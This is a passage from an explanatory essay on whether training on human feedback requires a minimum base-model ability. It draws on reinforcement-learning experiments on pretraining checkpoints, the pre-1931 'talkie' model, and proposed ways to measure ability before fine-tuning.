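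Successfully training a half-billion-parameter model on human feedback in 2026 would therefore show that the method doesn't require a larger model. It wouldn't rule out a minimum level of ability, because the 2026 model may be far more capable than the 2019 model.

### Changing only the original training

The cleanest way to vary ability is to apply the same training to one model at different points in its original training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied the same reinforcement learning to each copy, rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems.

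Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early. With a base model trained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of school problems solved from about 2% to about 18%. But with base models trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds didn't improve at all, and the 18% comes only from runs that succeeded. As in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a weak model seems to make failure more likely but not certain. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-cost open model, similarly warns that undertrained models may be too weak to give stable results after fine-tuning.

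On harder competition problems, Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of improving the base model. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller original both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's original training made its gain much larger. By the formula above, the bigger model took more than three times as much compute. The gain apparently depended on ability at the task itself, which the extra text supplied with less compute than extra parameters did.

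Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve its training problems without making it better at new ones. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), OLMo, LLaMA and Qwen models all learned to solve their training problems under the same set-up. LLaMA and Qwen also improved on new problems, but OLMo did not. These experiments all used problems with checkable answers, so they can't show where a threshold for human feedback would lie.

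### Modern methods on a model from 1930

A better test of the engineering explanation would apply today's methods to a base model that is weak by today's standards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came close to this in *Introducing talkie*, although their aim was to build a model whose knowledge was limited to the past. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Radford had helped Christiano with his failed prototype in 2017.

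To turn talkie into an assistant, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on instructions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used DPO on talkie's own answers to new prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. During this stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions on held-out prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they did another round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

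Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base model scored about as high as the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag (49.8% to 48.8%) and somewhat higher on school science questions. Careful preference training therefore substantially improved a model with roughly GPT-2's scores on modern tests, which makes a high capability threshold for following instructions less likely. Earlier DPO experiments on GPT-2 itself had covered only narrower tasks.

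But these scores understate talkie's ability because the tests use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in the prose of the 1800s, talkie scored 52.3% and GPT-2 scored 41.2%. The largest GPT-2 is also twice the size of the 2019 model. Claude supplied the training judgments and also rated the results. Even then, a rating of 3.4 is far from perfect. The experiment therefore can't show that the 2019 model would have made a good assistant.

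*Chronologic* (2026), a separate test of how well models represent the past, also shows an improvement. After all its fine-tuning, talkie's score on writing tasks rose from 12.6 to 32.9, but its score on knowledge questions rose only from 20.3 to 22.6. The training changed talkie's writing more than its knowledge, as it does with modern models.

### When the original training contains instructions

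Recent base models have often been trained on instructions before fine-tuning starts. The text that Bansal and colleagues used for their base model included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Other developers add questions and answers written by language models, and any web crawl since late 2022 can pick up people's conversations with ChatGPT. In Interconnects in 2023, Lambert suspected that future models would need no separate instruction tuning because their original training would contain more instruction data.

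This complicates the comparison between old and new models, because newer base models may already behave partly like assistants. Suppose one base model answers a request directly 1% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, and that training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 10. The first model then answers directly 9% of the time and the second 87%. Training looks nearly useless on the first model, even though it changed the odds by the same factor in both. The second model may have started at a higher rate simply because its pretraining data contained more conversations, and it may have no more knowledge than the first.

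If that is what makes recent small models easy to train, their success is partly due to engineering earlier in training. It couldn't then be credited entirely to the models' ability, and it wouldn't show that the fine-tuning recipe alone would have worked on GPT-2.

But chatbot transcripts probably don't explain the results of Wang and colleagues. Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so its training text can have contained very few such transcripts, yet it finished far ahead of OPT and Pythia. Talkie is an even clearer case, because its original training text almost certainly contained no chatbot conversations, though it included some later material by mistake, such as details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the modern influence on talkie came through Claude during fine-tuning.

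### Measuring ability before the training

Researchers who define the threshold by ability have to measure ability before the human-feedback training and without reference to its result. Otherwise, a defender of the threshold could explain away any result by saying that a small model that succeeded must have been capable enough, or that a large one that failed must not have been. Ability would then mean only that the training worked, and no experiment could count against the threshold.

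One such measure is how well the base model predicts ordinary text. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers can convert the loss to

bits per byte = total loss on the text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

where the loss uses natural logarithms. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.6 and its tokens average 3.5 bytes. The first needs 0.96 bits per byte and the second 1.07, so the first predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Both models must read the same text, and the choice of text still matters. Luo and colleagues found that historical models predicted descriptions of events less well once the events fell after the end of their training data.

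Benchmark scores from before fine-tuning are another option if the test doesn't require the model to behave like an assistant. Luo and colleagues asked models to explain historical events that their training text could have covered. By the more lenient of two standards, the base versions of TypewriterLM and talkie answered only 6% and 9% of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning, they answered about 20% and 53% correctly. The recipes differed, but the base models probably scored low partly because they couldn't answer questions in the expected form, and not only because they lacked knowledge. HellaSwag only checks which continuation a model rates most likely, and on that test talkie was already well ahead before fine-tuning.

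A third measure is how many problems a base model solves at least once in a fixed number of tries. Bansal and colleagues measured this after giving their base models eight worked examples, and the models that scored higher generally did better after reinforcement learning. For summaries, careful labelers could count how often a base model writes at least one accurate summary in, say, 32 attempts.

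Compute is also independent of the outcome, but it is a cruder measure. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages with the same compute, and it scored higher than talkie on average, even when they left out questions about things unknown in 1930. Scanning errors in talkie's training text may be part of the reason. In their experiments, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old books performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute.

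Any of these measures would make the threshold claim testable. Its defenders would have to name the task, the measure and the cutoff in advance, and the claim would be wrong if a base model below the cutoff clearly benefited from human feedback. The 2019 model could be part of such a test, because OpenAI released GPT-2 at that size and anyone can still measure it.
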